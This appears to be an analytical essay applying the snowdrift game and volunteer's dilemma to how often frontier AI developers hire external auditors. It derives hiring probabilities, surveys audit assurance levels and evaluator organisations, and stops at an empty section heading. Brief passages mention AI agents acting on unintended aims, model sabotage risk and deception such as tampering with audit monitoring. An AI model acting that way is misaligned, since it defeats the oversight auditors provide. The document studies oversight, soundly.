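# Third-party audits of frontier AI and the snowdrift game: does the mixed equilibrium predict how often auditors are hired?

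## The snowdrift game and the hiring of AI auditors

The snowdrift game is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It describes a burdensome job that benefits everyone once somebody does it, but that each person would rather leave to somebody else. Independent audits of advanced AI systems seem, at first sight, to be this kind of job. An audited company spends money and staff time and gives up some secrecy, while the result can reassure or warn many outsiders.

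The companies here are frontier developers, which build AI models at or near the state of the art. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The snowdrift game offers a numerical prediction for situations like this. In one of its solutions, the mixed equilibrium, each player does the job with a specific probability, and these probabilities determine the risk that nobody does it. No published study seems to have fitted this prediction to the record of AI audits. Doing so requires a precise description of the game and an even more precise description of what an auditor sells.

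### Two drivers and a snowdrift

*Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2008) sets out the standard story. A snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers heading home in opposite directions. Each can shovel or stay in the car. Getting home is worth *b* to each driver, clearing the drift takes labour worth *c*, and *b* is greater than *c*. If both shovel, they split the labour. If only one does, the other gets home without doing any work. If neither does, both stay stuck.

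The table gives one driver's payoff in each case. The numbers in brackets are an illustration, with *b* = 10 and *c* = 4.

| | The other driver shovels | The other driver stays put |
|---|---|---|
| **This driver shovels** | *b* − *c*/2 (8) | *b* − *c* (6) |
| **This driver stays put** | *b* (10) | 0 (0) |

In the snowdrift game, a driver does better to shovel if the other driver won't. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, a lone contributor ends up worse off than if nobody had contributed, so not contributing is the better choice whatever the other player does.

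Many sociologists think the snowdrift game resembles actual cooperation problems more closely, according to Scientific American's *Who should shovel the snow?*, because in real life a betrayal often hurts the betrayer too. For AI audits, though, using this game requires the substantial assumption that a developer would rather pay for an audit alone than have no audit. If an audit costs a developer more than it is worth to that developer (*c* > *b*), the predicted hiring rate is zero.

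### Equilibrium, pure and mixed

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. In the table, when both drivers shovel, either can raise their payoff from 8 to 10 by stopping. When both sit, either can raise their payoff from 0 to 6 by shovelling. When exactly one shovels, neither can gain by switching, because the shoveller would drop from 6 to 0 by stopping and the idler from 10 to 8 by joining in.

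So the game has two equilibria in pure strategies (fixed choices such as "shovel"). Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which the other shovels, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs.

In a mixed strategy, a player chooses at random with set probabilities. The snowdrift game has a third equilibrium in which both drivers do this, each shovelling with the same probability *p*. At that probability, shovelling and sitting must have the same average payoff, because otherwise each driver would always choose the better one. With the illustrative numbers, *p* is 3/4. A driver who sits then gets 10 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, which averages 7.5. A driver who shovels gets 8 three times out of four and 6 otherwise, which also averages 7.5. Both drivers sit one time in sixteen, and then nobody gets home, although either would have gained by clearing the road alone.

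The mixed equilibrium can arise without drivers or company boards choosing at random. Zheng and colleagues model a large population where some people shovel, others don't, and people tend to copy whoever is doing better. The mix stops changing when both types get the same payoff, and *p* is the share who shovel. For audits, *p* is the contribution rate, the probability that a given company hires an auditor. The provision rate, *P*, is the probability that at least one company hires an auditor. In the two-driver example, *P* is the probability that at least one driver shovels, which is 15/16.

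The driver who sits while the other shovels is free-riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* separates two ways in which the temptation to leave the work to others does damage. Sometimes the good never appears at all, and sometimes a few people produce it, inefficiently, while the rest enjoy it. The encyclopedia does not count the game of chicken as a free rider problem, however, and Zheng and colleagues treat chicken and snowdrift as the same game. (In chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and each hopes that the other will swerve.)

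That reservation has some merit. The two drivers' combined payoff is 2*b* − *c* whether one or both of them shovel, which is 16 in the example. A driver who leaves the work to the other therefore takes an unfair share but doesn't reduce the total, which falls only when neither shovels and the road stays blocked. For audits, free-riding can still simply mean benefiting from an audit that someone else paid for.

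The number of players also matters. The encyclopedia quotes David Hume's observation in his *Treatise* of 1739–40 that two neighbours may agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand never could, because each would look for a pretext to leave the burden to the rest. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues find that in the many-player snowdrift game, the share of contributors falls as the group grows. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so it is closer to Hume's two neighbours than to his thousand. These developers can talk to one another, whereas the mixed equilibrium assumes that players choose separately.

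### What an auditor sells

A third-party evaluation is any test of a model by an organisation other than its developer, regardless of who pays or how much access the tester has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit more narrowly, as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep, secure access to non-public information. A researcher who probes a chatbot through an ordinary account has therefore carried out an evaluation but not an audit. An auditor would also want to read the incident reports, ask staff who approved the release, and confirm that the tested model is the one customers are using.

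The number of audits so far depends heavily on where one draws this line. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. They did count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples at their lowest level. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, drew on internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees for the review.

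In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors primarily need access to people.

"Audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to years of surveillance, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Auditors at higher levels accept fewer claims without checking them.

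| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What could still slip through | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Outputs of several model versions; some internal information about the audited system | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's inner workings; internal safety documents; staff in several departments | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
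| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, with continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and governance, with unannounced inspections | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues offer their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of the year, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the developers closest to the state of the art.

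These figures are an incomplete estimate of *c*, because an audit also takes up staff time and risks exposing trade secrets to outsiders, and both burdens grow with the audit level. The figures also show a weakness in the analogy. The road in the story is either clear or blocked, whereas a company that hires an auditor must also choose how thorough the audit will be, and an AAL-1 audit is perhaps like clearing only part of the road.

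### Who does the work

Much of the specialist expertise is in non-profits such as METR, SecureBio (which assesses biological risks) and Transluce (which emphasises tests of a model's internal workings). In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues also counted Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by AI systems, as a non-profit. Commercial firms also evaluate models, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists the consultancy Accenture among the company's evaluators. The main government evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which have both tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before release.

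AI auditing is a small field. Brundage and colleagues put its dedicated workforce at a few hundred full-time employees, with perhaps 21 to 50 at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research and more than 100 technical staff at the UK institute. In the Scientific American version of the snowdrift story, both drivers have a shovel, but frontier developers can't assume that an auditor will be available. Brundage and colleagues think auditors could not meet the demand if all frontier developers asked for audits at the highest levels at once.

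The newest arrangement is the embedded assessment, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

People disagree about whether evaluators who work this closely with a developer can remain independent. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that no frontier developer own or govern its evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among the staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The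 dispute matters for the game because the benefit *b* depends on whether people believe the auditor. An audit that nobody trusts costs as much as any other but provides no benefit.

Government testers don't fit the snowdrift game well, because a developer grants them access but doesn't hire them. They are more like a municipal snowplough, which gives a driver who expects it less reason to shovel. A count of hired auditors alone could therefore make developers seem to be neglecting audits when government testers have already done part of the work.

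### One report, many readers

An audit can serve everyone because, once its report is written, any number of people can read it at no extra cost. Customers can rely on it instead of testing the model themselves, which matters most to those without their own AI specialists. Insurers can use it to price cover, and investors can use it to judge what they are investing in. Governments can consult it before they buy or regulate a system. Brundage and colleagues argue that even rival developers gain, because auditors who work with several companies can spread good practice among them, and because one company's failure can discredit all the others. After the Chinese milk scandal of 2008, for example, distrust spread from company to company and lasted for years.

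METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a real example. It covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the risk that they act on aims their developers never intended. All four companies took part, and anyone can read the report.

Still, the benefit of an audit is partly private, whereas clearing the snowdrift helps both drivers equally. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, but only a summary to the public. They also expect a developer that passes a rigorous audit to gain a market advantage over its rivals. And an audit of one company's models provides little evidence about whether another's are safe.

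### What the records would have to look like

If frontier developers are in a snowdrift game and have settled into its mixed equilibrium, companies should hire auditors some of the time, at a rate that fits the cost-benefit ratio *c*/*b* and the number of players. Over the years, no single company would always be the one to hire an auditor. Whether one company hired an auditor for a given round of models would not help predict whether another did, and occasionally a round would pass without an audit.

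Other patterns would count against the mixed equilibrium. If one company always hired and the rest never did, that would look like a pure equilibrium. Companies all hiring together, as the six have pledged to do by the end of December, would suggest an agreement or outside pressure. Testing the mixed equilibrium therefore means checking whether it implies both the observed hiring rate and the pattern of hiring across companies and over time.

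## Theory: how often the mixed equilibrium says an audit is bought

In the mixed equilibrium, as with the two drivers, a company gets the same average payoff whether or not it hires an auditor. Solving this condition for *p*, the contribution rate, gives the prediction.

The predicted frequency of audits depends on how much each company pays when two hire auditors at once. In the snowdrift game, they split a single cost *c*. In the volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann introduced in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), everyone who contributes pays the full cost.

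The examples below set *b* to 1 and *c* to 0.4, which gives the same cost-benefit ratio *c*/*b* of 0.4 as in the story of the two drivers. An audit therefore costs a company 40% of what it is worth to that company. This ratio is an illustration and not an estimate for any real developer.

### Two companies

Suppose company B hires with probability *p*, and company A is deciding what to do. If A doesn't hire, it gets *b* when B hires and nothing otherwise, which averages *bp*. If A hires, it gets *b* for certain but has to pay. In the snowdrift game, A pays *c*/2 when B also hires and *c* when B doesn't, which averages *c*(1 − *p*/2). The two choices are worth the same when

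*b* − *c*(1 − *p*/2) = *bp*, which gives *p* = (*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *c*/2).

With the example numbers, this gives the drivers' *p* of 0.75 again, and a provision rate *P* of about 0.94.

In the volunteer's dilemma, A pays the full *c* if it hires, whatever B does. The condition becomes *b* − *c* = *bp*, so *p* = 1 − *c*/*b*, or 0.6. The probability that neither company hires is 0.16, so *P* is 0.84. Weesie and Franzen (1998) compare the two games in detail in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* and show that with two players, sharing the cost exactly doubles the odds that a player contributes, whatever the cost-benefit ratio. In the example, the odds rise from 3:2 to 3:1.

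### Any number of companies

With *N* companies paying in full, A's audit makes a difference only if none of the other *N* − 1 companies hires. The probability of that is (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1), where ^ means "to the power of". Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, compare this kind of quantity to the chance that a single vote decides an election. A gains *b* if its audit is decisive and pays *c* in any case, so hiring breaks even when

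(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = *c*/*b*, which gives *p* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N* − 1)).

The probability that nobody hires is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)).

For six companies, (1 − *p*)^5 must be 0.4. The fifth root of 0.4 is about 0.833, so each company hires with probability 0.167. The probability that nobody hires is 0.4 × 0.833, or about 0.333, so *P* is about 0.67. *P* was 0.84 with two companies, so adding four potential buyers makes an audit less likely.

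This follows from the break-even condition, which fixes the chance that none of a company's rivals hires at *c*/*b*, however many rivals there are. Adding new rivals doesn't make it more likely that at least one hires, because the existing ones hire less often, exactly cancelling the gain. The company itself also hires less often, so the chance that nobody hires, which is *c*/*b* multiplied by 1 − *p*, rises towards *c*/*b* as *p* shrinks. A company with no rivals would hire every time, since *b* is greater than *c*.

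*The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) gives a biological example in which animals see a predator and any of them can raise the alarm at some risk to itself. If the harm from raising the alarm is 30% of the harm from an attack, nobody raises it 9% of the time in a pair, 26% in a group of ten and 29% in a group of fifty.

When the companies share the cost, the only new step is to find what a company that hires should expect to pay. Somebody pays *c* whenever at least one company hires, so the whole group pays *cP* on average, and each company's average payment is *cP*/*N*. A company pays only in the fraction *p* of cases when it hires, so its average payment in those cases is *cP*/(*Np*). Since *P* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, hiring breaks even when

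*c*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*]/(*Np*) = *b*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1).

Zheng and colleagues derive an equivalent equation and solve it numerically for five or more players. With six companies and *c*/*b* = 0.4, *p* ≈ 0.27 and *P* is about 0.85. A company that hires an auditor then expects to pay about 0.21*b* instead of 0.4*b*.

The next table compares the two versions at *c*/*b* = 0.4. Weesie and Franzen published the contribution and provision rates for two, four and eight players. Their figures differ from those in the table by at most 0.01 because of rounding. The remaining figures are new calculations from the equations above.

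| Companies | *p*, full cost | *P*, full cost | Average number that hire, full cost | *p*, shared cost | *P*, shared cost | Average number that hire, shared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 1.59 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 1.61 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| Very many | near 0 | 0.60 | 0.92 | near 0 | 0.80 | 1.62 |

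Sharing makes audits more likely in every row, but Weesie and Franzen prove that *p* and *P* both fall with group size in both games. Even in a huge group, where each contributor's share might be tiny, there is still a real chance that nobody contributes.

Zheng and colleagues also offer an approximation for large groups, but it is inaccurate here. For six companies it gives a contribution rate of 0.15, little more than half the correct value. Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay*, note that the approximation works only when the cost is almost as large as the benefit. Their replacement gives 0.27 for the same example, which agrees with the full equation.

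### Two auditors, two bills

Two companies that each hire an auditor normally sign separate contracts and pay separate fees, so the audit market is closer to the volunteer's dilemma than to the strict snowdrift game. To use Weesie and Franzen's examples, the companies are more like bystanders who each go to the full trouble of phoning the police about a crime than neighbours painting a community centre, who each have less to paint if more people come.

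Frontier developers could approximate the shared-cost version by forming a consortium that buys one audit and splits the auditor's fee among its members. The audited company alone would still bear the staff time and the exposure of trade secrets, so a consortium would probably fall between the two versions. For six companies at *c*/*b* = 0.4, the contribution rate would then be between 0.17 and 0.27.

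A consortium could also draw lots to decide which willing member pays the whole fee. Weesie and Franzen show that this makes no difference to players who care only about their average payoff, because with three willing members, a one-in-three chance of paying the full cost is as bad as paying a third of it for certain. Risk-averse players contribute less often under a lottery than under an equal split. Companies that dislike unpredictable bills should therefore prefer to divide the fee.

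Costs might also fall faster than an equal split implies, for instance if cooperating companies can pool their expertise. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, show that if these savings are large enough and the cost is low enough, a larger group can be more likely to produce the good. Whether *P* falls with group size therefore depends on how contributors divide the work, but *p* falls in all three models.

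### One audit on average, and none a third of the time

With six companies, and each one that hires an auditor paying the full price, the average number that hire is almost exactly one per round (one occasion on which every company decides). The game requires only one audit, so someone who averaged the audits per round over many years might conclude that the market was working perfectly.

Although the average is one audit per round, the number varies widely. Nobody hires in about 33% of rounds, exactly one company hires in 40%, and two or more hire in 27%. Duplicate audits in some rounds offset missing audits in others when the average is calculated, but they don't help anyone who needed an audit in a round that had none.

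Here the contribution rate is 17% and the provision rate is 67%, while the efficient rate is exactly one audit in every round. If the companies took turns, each would hire in one round out of six, which is also 17%. The contribution rate can therefore look efficient when the provision rate is far from efficient.

If the six companies always bought exactly one audit, their combined payoff would be 6*b* − *c*, or 5.6 in the example. In the mixed equilibrium it is 3.6. Almost all of the 2.0 difference comes from rounds without an audit, because the companies still pay for about one audit per round on average.

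Each company's payoff in the equilibrium is 0.6, or *b* − *c*, which it could guarantee itself by hiring every time, whatever the others did. It is therefore unclear why a company would randomise, a weakness Diekmann noted in his original paper. Weesie and Franzen report that the game theorist John Harsanyi thought rational players should contribute, which here means all six companies would hire in every round. This isn't an equilibrium, since any of the six could save the cost by stopping, but cautious boards might still prefer a guaranteed 0.6 to a gamble with the same average. The objection doesn't apply to the shared-cost game, where each company's payoff in the six-company equilibrium is about 0.79.

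Diekmann also considers "superrationality", in which all players use the probability that would be best for them if everyone used it. For six companies paying in full, that probability is about 0.42. The chance that nobody hires would then be only 4%, and each company's payoff would rise from 0.6 to 0.79. This isn't an equilibrium either, because a company that stopped hiring while the other five continued would raise its own payoff to 0.93.

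### Companies with unequal costs and benefits

So far, every company in the model has had the same cost-benefit ratio. Real developers differ in how much an audit disrupts them and how much they would gain from it, and these differences have an odd effect in the mixed equilibrium.

In this example, two companies pay in full. A's ratio is 0.4, as before, but B's is only 0.2, perhaps because B has tidier records and an auditor needs less of its staff's time. A breaks even when the chance that B doesn't hire is 0.4, and B breaks even when the chance that A doesn't hire is 0.2. In the mixed equilibrium, both break even, so B hires 60% of the time and A hires 80% of the time, even though audits are cheaper for B.

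In the equal case, where both ratios were 0.4, both companies hired 60% of the time. Halving B's cost raises A's hiring rate to 80% and leaves B's unchanged, because each company's rate has to keep the other indifferent between hiring and not hiring. With a lower cost, B would always hire unless A became more likely to hire.

Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, derives the result for any number of players. Call the cost-benefit ratio of company *i* *r*ᵢ, the probability that it doesn't hire *q*ᵢ, and the probability that nobody hires *Q*. Company *i* breaks even when the probability that all the others fail to hire equals *r*ᵢ. Since the companies choose independently, that probability is *Q*/*q*ᵢ, so

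*q*ᵢ = *Q*/*r*ᵢ.

Because *Q* is the same for every company, a company with a higher ratio hires more often. Multiplying the *N* break-even conditions together gives *Q* as the product of all the ratios, raised to the power 1/(*N* − 1).

In larger groups, a company with a slightly lower ratio can hire much less often than the others. If five of six companies have a ratio of 0.4 and the sixth has 0.35, the sixth hires about 7% of the time and the others about 19%. In one of Diekmann's five-player examples, four players have a ratio of 0.5 and one has 0.4. The four contribute 20% of the time, and the lowest-cost player only 1%.

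If the sixth company's ratio dropped below about 0.32, the equation would put its probability of not hiring above 1, so no equilibrium in which all six companies randomise would exist. With only two companies, an equilibrium in which both randomise always exists.

Diekmann called the finding "a very paradoxical result" and doubted that people would behave this way. In his example, three bystanders see someone drowning, and only one of them can swim. In the mixed equilibrium, the two who can't swim are more likely to jump in than the one who can. Similarly, when a member of a price cartel undercuts the agreed price, the firm that could punish it most cheaply is the least likely to punish it.

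Applied to audits, the mixed equilibrium predicts that a developer with an unusually large stake in public trust, and therefore a large *b*, will hire auditors less often than its rivals. Most people would expect the opposite. If the companies with the most to gain hire auditors most often, that would be substantial evidence against the mixed equilibrium, but investigators would need to measure *c* and *b* independently of the hiring record.

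### One company that always hires

In the pure equilibria of the two-driver game, exactly one driver shovels. *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (Koh, Kumar and Goh, 2024) gives a short proof that the same holds for any number of players. The proof is for a game in which contributors share the cost, but the same steps work when each contributor bears the full cost.

There are therefore *N* pure equilibria, one for each company that might hire the auditor, and all of them achieve the efficient rate. With six companies, the one that hires gets a payoff of 0.6 and the other five get 1. Even the company that hires does no worse than in the mixed equilibrium of the full-cost game, where every company gets 0.6.

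As with the drivers, nothing in the equal game singles out any player. Game theorists who want identical players to be treated identically are therefore left with the mixed equilibrium, even though it may seem an odd choice here.

Differences between companies may determine which one hires an auditor. Diekmann discusses Thomas Schelling's idea that people coordinate on whichever solution stands out, which here would be for the strongest player to act. When someone is drowning, for example, everyone expects the strongest swimmer to help, and the swimmer knows this. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's formal theory of how to choose between equilibria gives the same result. If all companies benefit equally and one has a lower cost than the others, that company hires and the rest don't. In the mixed equilibrium, that company is instead the least likely to hire, so which companies hire is as informative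 as how many do.

Companies could also take turns buying the audit. Archetti describes Florida scrub jays, which live in family groups and keep watch for predators in shifts that hardly overlap. Six developers that took turns would each average about 0.93 per round, but they would have to agree on an order and keep to it. In his original paper, Diekmann concludes that the question of a rational strategy has a definitive answer only when players can communicate freely. Frontier developers can talk to each other, so a rota is at least possible.

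Timing can have some of the same effect. Fontanari and Santos note that if two players choose one after the other, the stable outcome is for one to contribute and the other not to. If the first company refuses to hire an auditor, the second gets *b* − *c* by hiring one and nothing otherwise, so it hires. Developers release models at different times, and a company might gain by making its refusal clear before its rivals decide.

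### A probability or a share of the population

Evolutionary models treat *p* as the share of a large population that contributes, so no board has to choose at random. Small groups drawn at random from this population play the game.

Suppose groups have six members, the cost is 0.4 and each contributor pays it in full. If more than 17% of the population contributes, most groups already have a contributor and those who don't contribute do better, so some contributors notice and stop. If fewer than 17% contribute, enough groups get nothing that contributors do better, and more people start contributing. The share returns to 17% from either side. Chen, Gross and Dieckmann (2013), in *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas*, give the same formula for this stable share as Diekmann gives for a single player's probability of contributing.

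The shared-cost game behaves similarly. Fontanari and Santos show that a population made up entirely of contributors or entirely of non-contributors is unstable, so only the mixture is stable. Zheng and colleagues also simulated thousands of players who copied more successful players, and the final shares closely matched their equation.

The population interpretation justifies the mixed equilibrium better than assuming that each player chooses at random, but it doesn't fit frontier AI well. The models assume a huge population whose members keep meeting different partners, while frontier developers are a few known companies that keep meeting each other. If there are six developers, the share that hires an auditor can only be a multiple of one sixth.

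Repeated encounters between the same companies can also push them away from the mixed equilibrium. Suppose A and B each hire an auditor 60% of the time, and A's rate then rises to 65%. B now does better by never hiring, and once B stops, A does better by always hiring. The small change in A's rate has moved them to a pure equilibrium because B responded to A in particular, not to the average of a large population.

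The two interpretations also predict different hiring records. The hirers should keep changing if each company randomises afresh in every round, whereas if the population contains fixed types, the same companies should always hire and the rest never should. With six developers, one permanent hirer and five permanent free-riders would match the predicted share of 17%, but would match a pure equilibrium equally well. Distinguishing fixed types from a pure equilibrium would require data on more companies, or on many separate groups of them.

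### Predictions that data can test

The equations lead to five predictions. The numerical examples are new calculations for companies that pay in full, with *c*/*b* = 0.4 unless stated otherwise.

1. An individual company should hire less often when there are more companies. Between four companies and eight, the contribution rate should fall by more than half, from 26% to 12%. A conventional statistical test would need about 120 company decisions at each group size to detect a difference that large reliably.

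2. The chance of at least one audit should also fall as companies are added, but only slightly, from 71% with four to 65% with eight. Detecting this would take roughly a thousand rounds at each size, far more than the frontier AI industry could supply. Diekmann also shows that when companies are unequal, adding one doesn't always lower the provision rate.

3. Hiring should be independent across companies and, if they randomise afresh each time, across rounds. With six companies, about one round in nine should follow the pattern of no audit now and none in the previous round either. All six should hire together only about once in 45,000 rounds.

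4. Audits should be strategic substitutes, meaning that another company's audit makes a company less inclined to hire. Schlager, Clauß and Kuehn (2021), in *Stability analysis of multiplayer games on adaptive simplicial complexes*, spell out the best response in the shared-cost game, which is to contribute if nobody else does and to refrain if anybody does. If one of six companies announced that it would never hire, the contribution rate of the remaining five should rise from 17% to 20%. If one promised to hire every time, the others should stop.

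5. Among unequal companies, those with higher cost-benefit ratios should hire more often.

The third and fourth predictions are compatible because the mixed equilibrium assumes that companies decide without seeing each other's choices. A company can respond only to how often it expects its rivals to hire, and that expectation stays the same from round to round. Although audits are substitutes, one company's hiring should go with another's not hiring only when companies learn about a rival's audit, or a change in its policy, before they decide.

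The hiring rate is a weak test because *c* and *b* are hard to measure, and any rate above zero and below 100% fits the equation for some cost-benefit ratio. But the required ratio can be informative. If each of six companies hired half the time, the cost of an audit would have to be about 3% of its benefit to each company. If each hired five times out of six, the cost would have to be 1/7,776 of the benefit. An audit costing $1 million, the least that Brundage and colleagues expect for their second assurance level, would then have to be worth nearly $8 billion to every company, including those that didn't pay for it. If all six always hired, no positive cost would fit.

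## Theory: what changes when the game is fitted to an audit market

The basic game assumes that a company benefits as much from a rival's audit as from its own, that an audit can't harm the company that buys it, and that any company willing to pay can get one. All three assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. Changing them one at a time shows how much the prediction depends on each, and some changes move the contribution rate to 0 or 100%.

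The starting point is the version with six players who each pay the full cost, with *c*/*b* = 0.4, which gives *p* = 17% and *P* = 67%. Numbers and modified formulas without a cited source are new calculations.

### Who is playing?

The choice of players changes the audit game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether a situation is a free rider problem can also depend on which agents one considers. Climate change is a free rider problem for nations, because they will all end up worse off. It may not be one for individuals, because people who are old and rich today pass most of the harm on to the young and later generations.

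Rival developers are the obvious candidates, since they sign the contracts. For them to be in a snowdrift, one developer's audit would have to reassure the public about all of them. This is conceivable, since *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) mentions firms that free ride on their industry's good reputation. But each developer hires auditors to check only its own models. An audit could also make *b* negative for the whole industry if it revealed a flaw common to all frontier models. Dranove and Jin give a similar example, in which cigarette manufacturers were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if some brands were less harmful than others, because the news would depress demand for every brand.

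One audit comes closest to serving everyone when customers, insurers and investors depend on the same model. They all want to know the same things about it, and a second report would add little to a good first one. Dranove and Jin consider disclosure attractive under these conditions, when the total value of the information to consumers is large compared with the cost of collecting it.

In the snowdrift game, each player would rather pay the full cost than have nobody pay. Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and 10,000 business customers would each gain $1,000 from it. Together they would gain $10 million, but no single customer would buy it. Small customers therefore face an ordinary free rider problem, and the snowdrift game applies only to the few insurers, investors and large customers who would each gain more than $500,000 from the audit.

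Even these large players would face two obstacles. First, an auditor may struggle to get its readers to pay. Dranove and Jin report an argument by Durbin that people can infer quality from what others buy, so someone who sees a long line outside a well-reviewed restaurant needs the guidebook less. Similarly, a bank could watch which models its better-informed competitors adopt. The more serious obstacle is access. Anyone can buy a toaster and test it, but an auditor can see a developer's internal documents only if the developer allows it.

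Governments with testing institutes are another possibility. There are few of them, and an audit costs little compared with what a government has at stake, so *b* probably exceeds *c*. If one institute tested a model and shared its findings, others could skip the testing. But governments may not want to share findings that bear on national security, and they also run institutes to build their own expertise, which they can't get from another country's report.

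The last candidates are the donors who fund non-profit evaluators. Their gifts add up, whereas in the snowdrift game one contribution is enough. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* shows that when contributions add up in his model, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost provides everything and the others give nothing. A field with one dominant donor would fit that result. But a grant usually pays for staff and tools, which an evaluator can use only on the models it is allowed to access.

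So the companies that share the audit's benefit least can order it, but the people who share it most equally can't. The calculations below treat the six developers as the players, except where outsiders pay.

### A private gain from being audited

Suppose a company that hires an auditor gets an extra benefit *v* that its rivals don't share, perhaps because some customers buy only from audited suppliers. Hiring then costs it *c* − *v* in effect, and the break-even condition becomes

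(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = (*c* − *v*)/*b*.

If *v* is half the cost of the audit, or 0.2*b*, the contribution rate rises from 17% to 28% and the provision rate from 67% to 86%. If *v* is 0.3*b*, the rates are 37% and 94%. Once *v* exceeds *c*, each company does better by hiring whatever the others do, so all six hire and the game is no longer a snowdrift game.

Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994), in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, make the same point about running a university department. If the job brings enough prestige, pay and office space to make it "a plum", finding a volunteer is no problem. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, add that people may simply like being the one who helps. In their model, someone for whom this "warm glow" is worth at least the cost acts without waiting to see whether anyone else will. They classified between 15% and 36% of their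 experimental subjects as this type, depending on the cost and whether volunteers got public recognition.

One such player guarantees an audit. If one developer has a *v* above *c* and the other five have a *v* of zero, that developer always hires and the others never do. The hiring record would then look like a pure equilibrium.

A private gain also makes high hiring rates easier to explain. In the basic game, a hiring rate of five in six meant that a $1 million audit had to be worth nearly $8 billion to each company. With a private gain of $999,000, a shared benefit of about $8 million would be enough. But this makes the theory harder to test, because almost any hiring rate will fit if one can choose the private gain *v* freely. Testing it would require separate evidence of what an audit earns the company that buys it, such as contracts it would otherwise have lost.

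### The risk of a bad report

An auditor may find something that costs the developer customers, delays a release or attracts a lawsuit. If *L* is the expected loss from such findings, the break-even condition is

(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = (*c* + *L*)/*b*.

If an audit has a 10% chance of a finding that does damage worth 2*b*, *L* is 0.2*b*. This lowers the contribution rate to 10% and the provision rate to 46%. If *L* is 0.4*b*, the rates fall to 4% and 23%. Once *c* + *L* exceeds *b*, no company hires an auditor, even though every company would still benefit if a rival hired one.

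*L* is presumably larger for a company that suspects it has a problem. Paradoxically, the mixed equilibrium again predicts that this company hires auditors more often than a rival with the same *c*/*b* and a smaller *L*. If companies A and B both have a *c*/*b* of 0.4, but only B expects a further loss of 0.4*b* from bad findings, A hires 20% of the time and B 60%. If B's expected loss grows until its total cost exceeds *b*, B stops hiring altogether and A always hires.

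Publication raises *L* and can also affect what a company chooses to find out. Dranove and Jin discuss theoretical work by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell, in which a duty to disclose leads sellers to collect less information. A drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. A developer could keep *L* down by commissioning a confidential report, but outsiders would get little from it.

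### The developer's consent

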